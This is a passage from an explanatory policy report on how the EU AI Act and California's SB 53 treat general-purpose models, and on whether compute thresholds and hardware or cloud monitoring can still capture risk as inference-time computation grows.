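### General-purpose systems and state law

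A general-purpose chatbot has no original conformity assessment to compare a change with, because its provider didn't sell it for a high-risk use. CERRE argues that the rules on substantial modification therefore don't apply straightforwardly to it.

A company that uses a chatbot to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The position is less clear if the company gives the chatbot to all its staff and someone in personnel uses it to compare candidates, and less clear still if the chatbot's provider adds planning and tools and the resulting agent starts to do high-risk work that nobody specifically assigned to it. CERRE worries that a strict reading would turn many ordinary business users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper, and such companies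 have an interest in this question. CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

The Act has had separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). It presumes that a model above the compute threshold is this capable, but the provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model isn't (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A model also falls under these rules if technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*).

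The Commission could therefore designate a smaller model that becomes dangerous with a good scaffold or a large budget, if someone notices the danger and brings evidence of it to the Commission. Ord adds that the code of practice for these models requires developers to account for inference compute. So developers must consider run-time computation when they assess the risk of a model that has passed the threshold, even though it isn't used to decide whether a model passes.

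California's SB 53 is less flexible. According to Ord, it uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue threshold to identify the companies that must meet its transparency requirements. He notes that, unlike the European Act, it doesn't allow regulators to switch to a threshold based on capabilities.

| Rule | What triggers it | Can a run-time gain trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP of training | No |
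| EU designation of a model | High-impact capabilities or equivalent impact | Yes, if the Commission acts |
| EU reassessment of a high-risk system | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Yes |
| US executive order (revoked) | More than 10^26 FLOP of training | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP of training, and revenue | Not directly |

Because a revenue test doesn't depend on how a company divides its computation between training and use, it would keep a large developer under supervision even if that developer moved most of its spending to inference. But it would not cover a small company that builds an unusually good scaffold around someone else's published weights.

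### Thresholds as a first filter

Ord wants to keep compute thresholds. Large models also gain from extra inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training. A threshold also lets regulators concentrate on a handful of models rather than thousands. Ansari agrees that a threshold works as an initial screen, as long as other rules govern what happens after training.

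This defence is good if the aim is to find the most capable current models, but much weaker if the aim is to find every model that can do a particular kind of harm. Suppose a model needs the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP of training to help with some attack, and run-time improvements have the same effect as multiplying training compute by G. Models trained with 10^25/G FLOP can then help with the attack too. If G were 1,000, as in Ord's example, the threshold would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP to cover all of these models, and it would also cover many harmless ones.

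Ord considers adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use large inference budgets. But this would add complexity and lose some of the clarity that makes thresholds attractive. Testing capabilities directly, with a large inference budget, measures what regulators care about but costs more for each model. A sensible compromise might be to use a compute threshold to choose which models get a full evaluation, and to include models below it when there is good evidence of their capability.

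Defenders of compute-based rules can also point out that nobody can run thousands of powerful agents without many chips, and that regulators may be able to find those chips or require cloud companies to check who is renting them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring can currently distinguish training from inference by their patterns of computation, but warns that the patterns may become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work converge.

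An operation's hardware is easier to detect when the operation is large. A campaign with a million runs of 10^19 FLOP each would need as much computation as training a model at the European threshold. A single run would take about 28 hours at 10^14 useful operations per second, a speed that one server with modern AI chips can easily reach. Training works best with chips in one place, whereas Ord notes that inference can be spread across many sites. He therefore expects data centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls to become less effective. Hardware controls could still limit the scale of an attack, but they are unlikely to reveal a small group working on one valuable target.

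Cloud companies would see more than a regulator looking only for large data centres. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. This rating covers whether the technology exists, not whether it would stop a determined opponent. None of the 20 was adequate against a well-resourced state running its own models. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the controls built into it, though not those on the platform that hosts it. A second person rated seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, so the individual ratings are somewhat uncertain.

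Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. A training run usually involves a large, identifiable customer who rents many chips for a long time, while inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them generated by software. The provider can easily see that a customer has used 50 million tokens, but it may have to read the requests to tell whether the customer is defending a network or attacking one. Ansari notes that such monitoring intrudes much more on users' privacy than recording training runs does, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.
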